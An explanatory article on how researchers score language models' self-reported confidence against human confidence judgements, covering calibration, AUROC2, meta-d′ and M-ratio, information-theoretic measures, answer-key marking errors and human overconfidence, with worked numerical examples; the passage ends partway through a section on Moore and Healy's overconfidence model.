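# Validating AI self-reports of confidence against human explicit confidence judgements

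## What is an explicit confidence judgement, and why use it to check what an AI says about itself?

An explicit confidence judgement is a stated estimate, in numbers or words, of how likely one's own answer is to be correct. Psychologists have collected these judgements from people since the 1880s as part of the study of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce statements of the same form when a user asks how sure they are, and researchers now score these alongside human judgements. They do so partly because people act on a model's answers and need to know which ones to double-check. Confidence reports are also one of the few kinds of statement an AI system makes about itself that anyone can check against an answer key.

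Suppose a person is asked which country won the first football World Cup and answers "Uruguay, 80% sure", and a language model gives the same answer and the same figure. The person's figure is right if about four in five of all the answers that person gives at "80% sure" are correct, and the model's figure is right if the same holds for the model's answers. Uruguay did win, in 1930, but a single answer, correct or not, can't show whether either figure is right, since a claim of 80% allows for one miss in five.

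An "80%" confidence judgement is a claim about how often such answers are correct over many trials, so a single trial reveals almost nothing about its accuracy. Even with ten trials, someone whose "80%" answers are correct only 60% of the time will still get eight or more right about one time in six. Over a hundred trials, chance typically moves the count by only about four from the expected 80, so a true rate of 60% would be noticeable.

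### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions average a 60% chance of rain. If it rains on 60% of those days in the long run, the forecaster is well calibrated. The paper also points out that asking for a probability helps because anyone can check a rating of 0.7 against how often the answers were correct, whereas a rating of "4" on a laboratory scale means little outside the experiment.

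Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a system's correct answers from its wrong ones. A system can have perfect sensitivity and poor calibration, or the reverse. For example, a quiz contestant might get 60 out of 100 questions right, stating 100% confidence on every correct answer and 99% on every wrong one. This contestant's sensitivity is perfect because the higher number always marks a correct answer, but the numbers are almost useless as probabilities. Average confidence is 99.6% against an accuracy of 60%, and every answer given 99% confidence is wrong. A second contestant who also gets 60 right but states 60% confidence every time has perfect calibration and no sensitivity. A listener who learned the first contestant's habit could discard every 99% answer and keep only correct ones, but could not use the second contestant's confidence to tell which answers were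 right.

Researchers often express sensitivity as AUROC2, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 means perfect separation. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025), an overview of both literatures, illustrates the two properties with GPT-3.5, now an old model. On multiple-choice questions, its AUROC2 was 0.778, a modest separation, and its confidence exceeded its accuracy. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports values of 0.956 and 0.937 on 100 trivia questions for two families of models that wrote a confidence figure with each answer. The researchers calculated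 these values after auditing the benchmark for errors, since answer keys can also be wrong.

One overall estimate of accuracy cannot show sensitivity. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives the example of a participant who believes they got 75% of the answers in a memory test correct, and did. That participant is calibrated but might have no idea which answers were wrong. Fleming and Lau point out that a single rating cannot separate a tendency to rate oneself highly from a real inability to recognise one's errors, and they recommend collecting a judgement on every trial.

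### Why researchers start with confidence

Introspection was the core method of the new science of psychology in the late 19th century, but psychologists had no way to score the reports it produced. Sackur (2026) recounts in *Introspection* how the method stalled over disputes such as whether thoughts can occur without any sensory component. Both camps had only introspective evidence, so the argument ended in a standoff of "my introspection against yours". Sackur counts confidence judgements among the most successful topics since introspection returned as a legitimate field in the early 2000s. Decision-making was already well understood by then, which gave researchers a firm basis for checking people's reports.

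In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) see little reason to treat a language model's statement "I am in pain" as evidence of pain, because the training text contains many human reports of this kind and human raters may reward or discourage such statements in later training. They propose training models on many questions about themselves that have known answers, in the hope that the skill carries over to questions without known answers. They cite as a precedent earlier work that trained a model to state in words how likely it was to answer a question correctly.

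Self-reports of states such as happiness are harder to check because there is no answer key. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate states such as happiness and focus from 0 to 9 at every turn of 100 conversations per model. As a substitute for a key, they used a probe, here a direction in the network's internal activity that separates responses under a "happy" instruction from responses under a "sad" one. They had to validate the probe too, for instance by pushing the activity along that direction and having another model judge which reply sounded happier. Even where ratings and probe values were reliably related, the probe's value before the question accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the ratings. That seems to count against the ratings, but the probe could have missed the relevant state, and no reference book can settle the matter as it can for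 an answer like "Uruguay".

### Reports, behaviour and internal signals

In *Metacognition and Confidence*, Fleming (2023) defines confidence as a person's degree of belief that their own judgement, memory or other mental operation has succeeded or will succeed. Researchers don't observe this belief directly, but infer it from subjects' reports, their behaviour, or recordings of their internal activity.

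The familiar way to measure confidence is to ask for an explicit report. People press a button or mark a scale, and Sanders (2013) notes in *A computational framework for understanding decision confidence* that they must map an inner sense of magnitude onto the scale the experimenter chose. Experimenters use a written prompt to ask a language model for its confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model chooses from ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a tenth of the probability range. With one prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the model instead gives a whole number from 0 to 100. The model's written answer in either format is its verbal confidence.

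Behavioural confidence measures infer confidence from a choice. The subject may decline a hard trial, bet on an answer already given, or wait for a reward that comes only if the answer was correct, in which case a longer wait suggests more confidence. Kepecs and Mainen (2012), in *A computational framework for the study of confidence in humans and animals*, argue that the overt behaviour of trained animals can reveal confidence, so self-report is not the only way to study it. Behavioural measures also work with people. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* mentions a version that asks people which of two tasks they feel surer of completing correctly.

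Internal signals include the firing of neurons in people and animals and the probabilities a language model uses to generate text. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next token, a word-sized piece of text, across a very large body of writing. They then adjust it on sample dialogues and on human preferences between answers, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) describes. Given a question, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of "B" at the moment of answering therefore serves as a measure of the model's confidence in B, called token-probability confidence. For open-ended questions, researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "true".

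A language model generates the words "80% sure" token by token, the same way it generates its answer. The stated 80% is therefore separate from the probability the model assigns to that answer, and the two can differ.

| | People | Animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit report | Ratings, percentages, phrases | None in words or numbers | Verbal confidence |
| Behavioural measure | Declining, betting, waiting, choosing between tasks | Declining, betting, waiting | Keeping or withdrawing an answer, betting |
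| Internal signal | Neural activity | Neural activity | Token probabilities and other network activity, if the researcher has access |

Steyvers and Peters divide the field more coarsely, into explicit and implicit measures, and liken token probabilities to the waiting times of rats. They report that token probabilities tend to separate right from wrong answers better than verbal confidence does, and they take the gap as a sign that models represent more than they express. The comparison with rats is loose, because a rat that waits is acting and gives up time to do so, whereas a token probability is a quantity that a researcher reads from inside the model, which makes it closer to a neural recording. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) defends the use of token probabilities but classes them as a measure of fluency, which partly reflects how good the answer is and partly which strings of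 words are probable under the model. On that view, a model can have useful token probabilities without monitoring itself in any psychological sense.

### What the human judgements are for

*Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) proposes using one set of confidence-based methods to study all three. Human judgements can play three different roles in such work, and these are easy to confuse.

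In their most modest role, human confidence judgements serve as a comparison group. People and models answer the same questions and rate their confidence, and the researcher checks how similar the results are. Steyvers and Peters cite work of this kind in which both people and models tended towards overconfidence and could reach similar sensitivity, a finding that doesn't require people to be good at the task.

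Human confidence is a good standard for a machine to reach only if it is itself accurate. Henmon, an early experimenter whom Fleming and Lau quote, found that confidence and accuracy go together on the whole but that confidence "is not a reliable index of accuracy", and they think later research largely supports this. A model that matches people may therefore be only mediocre at judging its own accuracy. For a user who wants to know which answers to check, a better target is a model that can tell when it is wrong, whether or not people can do the same.

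Animal research needs human reports for another purpose, to help establish whether a behaviour reflects confidence. A rat that waits a long time for its reward might be confident or merely patient, and it cannot report which. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, relay one argument for the confident reading: people who choose the same "uncertain" option that animals use say they feel uncertain, and it would be odd to explain the same response quite differently when the subject cannot speak. Sanders tested the link for waiting and found that how long people were willing to wait correlated strongly with the verbal confidence they gave afterwards. The rats' waiting times also followed the patterns expected of a confidence measure. For this purpose, people's reports only have to rise and fall with the behaviour, even if they are not well calibrated.

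Researchers can test directly whether the anchor holds for language models, because models can both state their confidence and act on it. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) includes such a test on 20 models. It found a rank correlation of zero between how well a model's verbal confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones and how well its bets and its choices to keep or withdraw answers did so. The two measures came from different sets of questions, so the difference in response format may not fully explain the result. Still, the result does not support using one measure as a substitute for the other.

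### Construct validity

A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is meant to measure, not just something correlated with it. Comparing a model's confidence reports with an answer key isn't enough to establish this. If a model writes "60%" after every medieval history question and "95%" after every capital cities question, and is right 60% and 95% of the time, its reports are calibrated and fairly sensitive. But someone who knew only the question topics and the model's past scores could have produced the same reports.

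Šekrst sets two conditions for treating a machine's statement about itself as evidence of the state it reports: the statement must be about the machine that produces it, and it must be connected to that state. The topic-based "60%" does not meet the second condition, even though it scores well. Šekrst applied these conditions to statements about consciousness, in models far smaller than current chatbots, but they apply equally well to confidence. According to Steyvers and Peters, researchers typically think that human confidence rests on a separate evaluation of the evidence behind an answer. A language model may not make such an evaluation unless prompted to.

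A cruder failure is response style, a general habit of answering, such as always rating high, that hides differences between items. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes chat-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. According to *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), none of the earlier studies of model metacognition that it reviews screened for this sort of problem before analysing the numbers. Even strong results can depend on wording. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the confidence question without changing its meaning and kept the answers fixed, the stated confidence moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and 4% to 9% of decisions based on a cut-off of 0.8 changed.

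So "is it valid?" is too broad a question to answer in one go. The narrower ones are:

- If one system answers more questions correctly than another, are their confidence scores comparable at all?
- Which statistics separate sensitivity from a mere habit of rating high or low?
- How accurate are human confidence judgements, and when do they deserve to serve as a standard?
- When an animal declines a hard trial, does uncertainty drive the choice, or has the animal just learned which stimuli go badly?
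- Does "90% sure" mean the same from a person as from a model, given that each may use the scale in its own way?
- Do declining and betting measure in a language model what they measure in an animal?
- Does a model's stated confidence depend on an internal estimate of being correct, or on something else, such as commitment to an answer already given?
- If a system reports its confidence accurately, does that make its other statements about itself any more believable?

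## How is the accuracy of confidence reports scored, and when are the scores comparable?

Suppose a language model and a person each answer 100 questions and rate their confidence in each answer as either 90% or 60%. The model gets 80 right and the person gets 60.

| | Right at "90%" | Wrong at "90%" | Right at "60%" | Wrong at "60%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Person | 36 | 4 | 24 | 36 |

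When either the model or the person reports 90% confidence, nine in ten of those answers are right. When either reports 60%, only 40% are right, so both are overconfident at that level. They differ only in how often they use each level, so someone who hears a single answer and its confidence level should trust it equally whether it came from the model or the person. Yet the model does better on some standard scores of how well each judges its own answers, and the person does better on others.

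### Calibration scores

Mean overconfidence is the simplest score:

mean overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of answers that are correct

The model's average confidence is 0.84 and its accuracy is 0.80, so its overconfidence is 0.04. The person's average confidence is 0.72 and their accuracy is 0.60, so their overconfidence is 0.12. Underconfidence on some answers can cancel overconfidence on others, so a value of zero doesn't guarantee good calibration.

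Expected calibration error (ECE) removes the cancelling. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, take the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

The model's ECE is 0.8 × |0.90 − 0.90| + 0.2 × |0.40 − 0.60| = 0.04. The person's is 0.4 × |0.90 − 0.90| + 0.6 × |0.40 − 0.60| = 0.12, three times as large, even though both have the same gap between confidence and accuracy at each level. The person knows fewer of the answers and so says "60%", the level at which both are miscalibrated, three times as often. A lower ECE can therefore come from knowing more, even when each confidence level corresponds to the same accuracy.

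The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared distance between the stated probability f and the outcome c, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (f − c)²

Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The model scores 0.128 and the person 0.204. Fleming and Lau set out a standard way to split the score into parts:

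Brier score = outcome variance + calibration − resolution

Outcome variance is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is largest when half the answers are right. Calibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so smaller is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy, and larger is better. The model's Brier score is 0.16 + 0.008 − 0.04 = 0.128, and the person's is 0.24 + 0.024 − 0.06 = 0.204. The person has better resolution but a worse Brier score, mainly because of the outcome variance, which depends only on accuracy.

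### Separating right answers from wrong ones

AUROC2 depends only on the order of the ratings in pairs of one correct and one wrong answer:

AUROC2 = P(the correct answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(the two have equal confidence)

The model gives the correct answer higher confidence in 54% of such pairs and equal confidence in 42%. Counting each tie as half gives 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. The person's figures are the same.

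The name stands for the area under a curve. Researchers pick a cut-off between high and low confidence, then calculate the share of correct answers given with high confidence (the type 2 hit rate) and the share of wrong answers given with high confidence (the type 2 false-alarm rate). Each cut-off gives one point on the curve. With two confidence levels, there is only one cut-off. The model has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4, while the person has rates of 0.6 and 0.1. The person says "90%" less often than the model on both correct and wrong answers, but the area is the same for both.

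A respondent who adds ten points to every rating keeps the same AUROC2, because the order of the ratings doesn't change. Fleming and Lau therefore prefer it to older measures such as the plain correlation between confidence and correctness, which shifts when people give generally high or low ratings. But AUROC2 still depends on performance on the first-order task, a weakness that *The future of metacognition research* (2024) also points out. If one respondent found the questions easier, two respondents with the same AUROC2 may still differ in how well they judge their own answers.

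### Allowing for accuracy: d′, meta-d′ and M-ratio

Signal detection theory explains why accuracy matters. Take a task with two possible stimuli, such as a pattern that tilts left or right. The theory assumes that each presentation produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and that the curves for left and right have the same width but different centres. The observer answers "right" when the evidence falls above a criterion and "left" when it falls below. d′ is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations:

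d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of right-tilted patterns that the observer calls "right", and the false-alarm rate is the share of left-tilted patterns that the observer calls "right". The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve.

An observer can judge confidence by how far the same evidence lies from the criterion. If d′ is zero, every correct answer is correct by chance, and no rater could tell correct answers from errors. If d′ is large, most correct answers come from evidence far from the criterion and errors come from evidence close to it, so even a mediocre rater will separate them fairly well. First-order performance therefore limits how well a rater who has only this evidence can separate correct answers from errors.

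Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a correction in 2012. For any given d′ and criterion, the theory predicts the exact curve of type 2 hits and false alarms that an ideal observer would produce. The researcher works backwards from the observed ratings to the d′ that such an observer would have needed, which is meta-d′. Both quantities are in the same units, so they can form a ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

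A value of 1 means the ratings are as informative as the evidence behind the answers allows. Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 0.7 to mean that 30% of that evidence is lost in forming the confidence rating.

Suppose the 100 questions were two-way choices and neither respondent favoured one option. The model's hit rate is then 0.8 and its false-alarm rate 0.2, so its d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. The person's d′ is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.51. An ideal observer with two confidence levels could reach an AUROC2 of about 0.70 with the model's d′ but only about 0.56 with the person's. Both scored 0.75, so the person exceeded the score expected from their accuracy by much more than the model did. The fitted meta-d′ is about 2.77 for the model and 2.31 for the person, which gives M-ratios of about 1.65 and 4.55.

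The example's low confidence level produces the odd result that both ratios are above 1. On a two-way choice, an answer with a 40% chance of being right is worse than a coin toss, and an observer who knew this when answering would have picked the other option. If both respondents switched their answer whenever they said "60%", the model's accuracy would rise to 84% and the person's to 72%, and both would be perfectly calibrated. The pattern makes sense if each respondent learned something after answering, as people do when they notice they have just pressed the wrong button. On open-ended questions, the pattern needs no such explanation, because an answer with a 40% chance of being right may be the best one available.

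### Three language models on two-way tasks

The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to apply signal detection theory to language models. Servajean and Servajean (2026) report one of the largest tests of M-ratio in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks with two possible answers each. Each model judged whether 20,000 passages were positive or negative in tone, whether 10,000 sentences came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from each of 10,000 sentences. Every item went into a new conversation, and the model gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply.

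| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

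All nine M-ratios lie between 0.65 and 0.90, so the ratings always carried useful information, but less than the theory would allow. Within a single task, M-ratio and AUROC2 mostly agree because the models' d′ values are usually close together. They agree less across tasks. GPT-5's M-ratio barely changes, while its AUROC2 falls from 0.87 for tone to 0.73 for speech or writing. Over the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC2 and d′ have a rank correlation of 0.9. Most of the change in GPT-5's AUROC2 comes from how well it does the tasks, so AUROC2 alone would exaggerate how much its ability to judge its own answers varies between them.

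AUROC2 and M-ratio can rank the same two results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the tone task has a higher AUROC2 than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean chose this pair to show that this can happen, and nobody would normally compare different models on different tasks. But a comparison between people and a model can raise a similar problem even when both answer the same questions, because those questions may be easy for one and hard for the other.

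The missing-"the" task also shows that AUROC2 alone can make confidence reports look poor. Mistral's AUROC2 of 0.55 is barely above chance, but its M-ratio of 0.69 is moderate. Its AUROC2 is low partly because its d′ is low, and probably also because the models did not use the full confidence scale outside the tone task. This produces many tied ratings, which pull AUROC2 towards 0.5.

Signal detection theory rests on assumptions that may not hold for a language model. Servajean and Servajean ran a further experiment that partly tests them, in which they told the models that one of the two answers would be very risky if wrong. In theory, this should shift the criterion, c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], without changing d′. The criterion usually shifted in the expected direction. For GPT-5 on the missing-"the" task, it went from −1.43 when one answer was risky to 0.77 when the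 other was. But GPT-5's d′ also changed, by 41% between the neutral prompt and one of the warnings. The warning may have changed how the model did the task, or the model's evidence may not fit the equal-width bell curves that the theory assumes. In the second case, its M-ratio would be less trustworthy too.

### How well M-ratio holds up in people

M-ratio was meant to be unaffected by accuracy or general rating habits. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested M-ratio and 16 other measures on six large human datasets from perceptual tasks with two choices. In one test, to check that the measures respond to what they are meant to measure, Rahnev altered a few per cent of the trials, lowering confidence by one point where the answer was correct and raising it by one point where it was wrong. All 17 scores fell, as they should.

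The next tests compared easy and hard versions of the same task. Average AUROC2 was 2.29 standard deviations higher on the easiest version than on the hardest. M-ratio slightly overcorrected for this, and was 0.18 standard deviations lower on the easiest version. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′, as some researchers do instead, overcorrected more, with a score 0.58 standard deviations lower. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (2021) had already concluded from simulations and human data that M-ratio depends on accuracy, but much less than the difference does.

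Rating habits also affected the scores. When Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more confident, M-ratio rose by 0.27 standard deviations and AUROC2 by 0.51. In theory, such a shift leaves AUROC2 unchanged, but only if it preserves the order of the ratings. On a scale with few points, raising the ratings merges some levels and changes which answers tie.

M-ratio was also unstable over time. Seventy people did the same task on six days, and with 400 trials a day the agreement between their M-ratios on different days was only 0.42, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.84 for d′. This instability affects the average of a large group less than one person's score, so a model's M-ratio is more informative when compared with those of many people.

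Rahnev still recommends M-ratio as a default because no other measure clearly beat it, and advises using at least 100 trials, a single level of difficulty where possible, and tasks with a d′ above 1 (about 69% correct on a two-way choice). At lower d′, M-ratio becomes erratic because its denominator gets close to zero. The person in the worked example has a d′ of 0.51, so the M-ratio of 4.55 would be unreliable in a real experiment. Mixing easy and hard items also inflates M-ratio, and nearly any set of natural questions mixes them. Servajean and Servajean's sentences surely varied in difficulty, so their M-ratios may be somewhat too high. For such reasons, Rahnev warns against treating a value below 1 as proof of lost information, or one above 1 as proof of a gain.

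### Why meta-d′ fails on open-ended questions

M-ratio can't be calculated for open-ended questions such as "Which country won the first football World Cup?" The respondent doesn't choose between two stimuli, so there are no hits and false alarms from which to calculate d′, the denominator of M-ratio. Four-option questions cause a similar problem, and Rahnev notes that most measures of this kind apply only to two-way choices.

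The first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, a study by Jon-Paul Cacioli, tried to avoid this problem by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two stimuli, but Cacioli later withdrew the results. The study used 5,000 factual questions from the TriviaQA dataset and 3,000 from Natural Questions. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered each question at seven temperatures (settings that control how random a model's choice of words is), giving 224,000 answers in all. The study measured token-probability confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.

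In the worked example, treating "right" and "wrong" as the stimuli and "90%" and "60%" as the responses gives a "d′" of 1.53 for both the model (z(0.9) − z(0.4)) and the person (z(0.6) − z(0.1)). d′ should measure first-order performance, yet it is the same for both even though one got 20 more questions right than the other. Calculated this way, it measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, which meta-d′ is meant to measure. Dividing meta-d′ by this "d′" therefore gives a ratio close to 1 whatever the respondent does.

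Cacioli diagnosed this problem in the published M-ratios, which were near 1 by construction. The differences between models reflected how variable the evidence for correct answers was relative to the evidence for wrong ones. The models ranked almost the same on a direct measure of that imbalance as they had on M-ratio (a rank correlation of 0.95). Servajean and Servajean criticise the practice less strongly, saying that researchers can relabel answers in this way but that some of the theory's assumptions may then fail. Cacioli's argument is stronger, because a ratio whose numerator and denominator come from the same table can't show efficiency even if the assumptions hold.

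### Measuring confidence as information

The replacement measure comes from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*. It quantifies how much a confidence rating reduces one's uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no matter with probability p is its entropy, in bits:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is one half and zero when the outcome is certain. The information in the ratings is the entropy of correctness before hearing the confidence, minus the average entropy that remains afterwards:

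information = H(correct) − H(correct, given confidence)

For the model, 80% accuracy gives a starting entropy of 0.722 bits. The remaining entropy is 0.469 bits after a "90%" rating and 0.971 bits after a "60%" rating, when 40% of answers are right. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.469 + 0.2 × 0.971 = 0.569 bits, so the ratings carry 0.722 − 0.569 = 0.153 bits. For the person, the starting entropy is 0.971 bits and the average remaining entropy is 0.770 bits, so the ratings carry 0.201 bits.

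This calculation needs no bell curves and no two-way choice, only a confidence rating and a verdict of right or wrong. It does depend on accuracy, because a respondent who is nearly always right leaves little uncertainty to remove. Cacioli therefore uses one of Dayan's corrections:

normalised metacognitive information = information / H(correct)

The result is the share of the uncertainty that confidence removes, which is 0.211 for the model and 0.207 for the person. For scale, one participant in Dayan's data was right on 855 of 998 trials, and that participant's confidence ratings, split into high and low, removed 0.094 of the 0.593 bits of uncertainty, or about 0.16.

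| Score | Model | Person | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean overconfidence | 0.04 | 0.12 | Model |
| ECE | 0.04 | 0.12 | Model |
| Brier score | 0.128 | 0.204 | Model |
| AUROC2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Tie |
| M-ratio (if two-way) | 1.65 | 4.55 | Person |
| Information, in bits | 0.153 | 0.201 | Person |
| Normalised information | 0.211 | 0.207 | Near tie |

M-ratio and normalised information are both measures of metacognitive efficiency, but they give different results here. M-ratio compares the ratings with what an ideal observer could do using the evidence behind the answers, which is very little in the person's case. Normalised information compares them with perfect knowledge of which answers are right. Dayan also offers a version of normalised information that divides by the ideal observer's information, which would put the person far ahead again. In one of Dayan's simulations, a rater received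 good evidence that was not available when the answer was chosen, and M-ratio was 4.5, similar to the person's. Dayan argues that the quality of the answers is a poor basis for comparison in such a case and that the share of uncertainty removed is more useful.

The share of uncertainty removed also depends on accuracy, though. In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025) derived the most and the least information a respondent with a given accuracy can convey, assuming the respondent never gives the answer they think less likely. By their formulas, the highest possible normalised score on a balanced two-way task is about 0.45 at 80% accuracy, 0.32 at 70% and 0.18 at 60%. The model's 0.211 is therefore a little under half of its maximum, while the person's 0.207 is above the limit, which is possible only because their "60%" answers are worse than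 chance. Meyen and colleagues propose dividing by the attainable range instead, so that 0 and 1 mean the worst and the best possible at any level of accuracy.

The bell-curve assumption is a particular problem when comparing people with algorithms. At 70% accuracy, ratings based on bell-curve evidence carry about 0.06 bits of information about correctness, while ratings from a respondent who either knows the answer for certain or guesses blindly carry about 0.28 bits. People can show this second pattern on general-knowledge questions, because they often either know a fact or don't. If a person's confidence follows one pattern and a model's follows the other, their M-ratios can differ for reasons that have little to do with how well either monitors itself.

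Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, tested information measures on people who judged whether pairs of faces matched, and found that Dayan's measure and several related ones broadly agreed. Fitousi doubts that Dayan's version works for tasks with many alternatives, and proposes a broader one that uses the stimulus and the response rather than just whether the response was right. The extra detail is useful in a task with, for example, four stimuli and four responses. Open-ended questions have no short list of stimuli or responses, so researchers can usually score only whether each answer was right.

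All these information scores tend to be too high in small samples. Dayan and Cacioli correct for this by shuffling the ratings at random and subtracting the information that remains. The scores also rise when a respondent makes good use of more confidence levels, so the choice of rating scale affects them.

### When the answer key is wrong

Changing the measure reversed Cacioli's finding about which models were more efficient. The second version reported that the less accurate a model was on TriviaQA, the more informative its confidence was, with a rank correlation of −1.00 across the four models. That result also failed, this time because of how the answers were marked.

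A program had marked answers as correct if they matched a listed correct answer exactly or were a very similar string of characters. A model that wrote the correct name inside a longer sentence could therefore be marked wrong. Cacioli compared the program's verdicts with 1,200 human ones and found that the program had marked 53% of one model's correct answers wrong, and 26% of another's. The models differed greatly in how wordy they were, so the program penalised some far more than others.

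In the third version, from July 2026, the program also accepts a correct answer that appears within a longer one. Its agreement with human markers rose from 0.76 to 0.86, and every model's accuracy rose, by 2.7 to 13.3 percentage points. Mistral-7B gained the most, going from 42.7% to 56.0% on TriviaQA. Its normalised information fell from 0.328, the highest of the four models, to 0.206, the third highest. The correlation between a model's accuracy and how informative its confidence is weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and to zero on Natural Questions. With only four models, even −0.80 is weak evidence, and Cacioli no longer claims a link.

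The marking mistakes depended on the wording of an answer, as does the average probability of its tokens, which is probably why Mistral's confidence looked more informative than it was. Random mistakes would mostly have made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

Some of the findings held after the correction. Confidence was least informative on science and technology questions for all four models. Models with higher normalised information also gained more when Cacioli kept only the most confident half of the answers: Llama-3-8B-Base went from 47.8% to 74.0% correct, and Gemma-2-9B, which had the lowest score on TriviaQA, from 62.7% to 80.1%. AUROC2 ranked the models in the same order as normalised information, so the newer measure made no practical difference in this sample. The correction is incomplete, because people judged 18.4% of the answers that the improved program still rejects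 to be correct, and that rate varies between models by a factor of 2.4. The corrected paper's abstract also describes Gemma-2 as the least informative model on both sets of questions, but its results for Natural Questions put Mistral lowest.

The same danger exists when people and models are compared. People tend to type a word or two and chat models often write a sentence, so a strict marking program could make a model look less accurate and differently calibrated than it is. Using human markers who don't know whether a person or a model wrote each answer would reduce that risk, though this would take more work.

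### Matching accuracy

Researchers can also equalise accuracy beforehand instead of correcting for it afterwards. Fleming and Lau describe experiments that adjust the difficulty of a perceptual task for each person until everyone performs about equally well, which makes AUROC2 much easier to compare. A researcher could do the same with a person and a model by choosing questions for each so that both get, say, 70% right.

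But then the two respondents no longer answer the same questions. If the model's set has more science in it, its confidence may look worse only because of the topic, as Cacioli's results suggest. If both answer the same set, their accuracy usually differs. Researchers can compare them first on the full shared set and then on subsets with similar accuracy, to see whether the ranking holds. On two-way tasks, M-ratio is a further check if neither respondent is close to guessing.

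## How good are human confidence judgements as a standard?

People are right more often when they say they are more confident, but they are still wrong fairly often when they say they are certain. *From The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1977 experiment in which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. When people said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only 70% to 85% of the time.

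### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three errors that all go by that name:

- Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, like a student who believes they got five answers right out of ten when they got three.
- Overplacement is thinking one did better relative to other people than one did.
- Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. When researchers ask for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the length of the Nile, people tend to give one that is too narrow.

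Moore and Healy measured all three in 82 people, who each took 18 ten-question quizzes. After each quiz, but before seeing the answers, people estimated how likely each score from 0 to 10 was, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant.

| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overplacement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.04 |
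| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, people thought they had scored about twice as much as they had, yet they also placed themselves too low compared with others. On the easy quizzes, both errors were reversed. Moore and Healy explain this by assuming that people have only a rough impression of how they did, and so pull their estimate towards the score they expected beforehand:

estimated score = w × expected score + (1 − w) × impression

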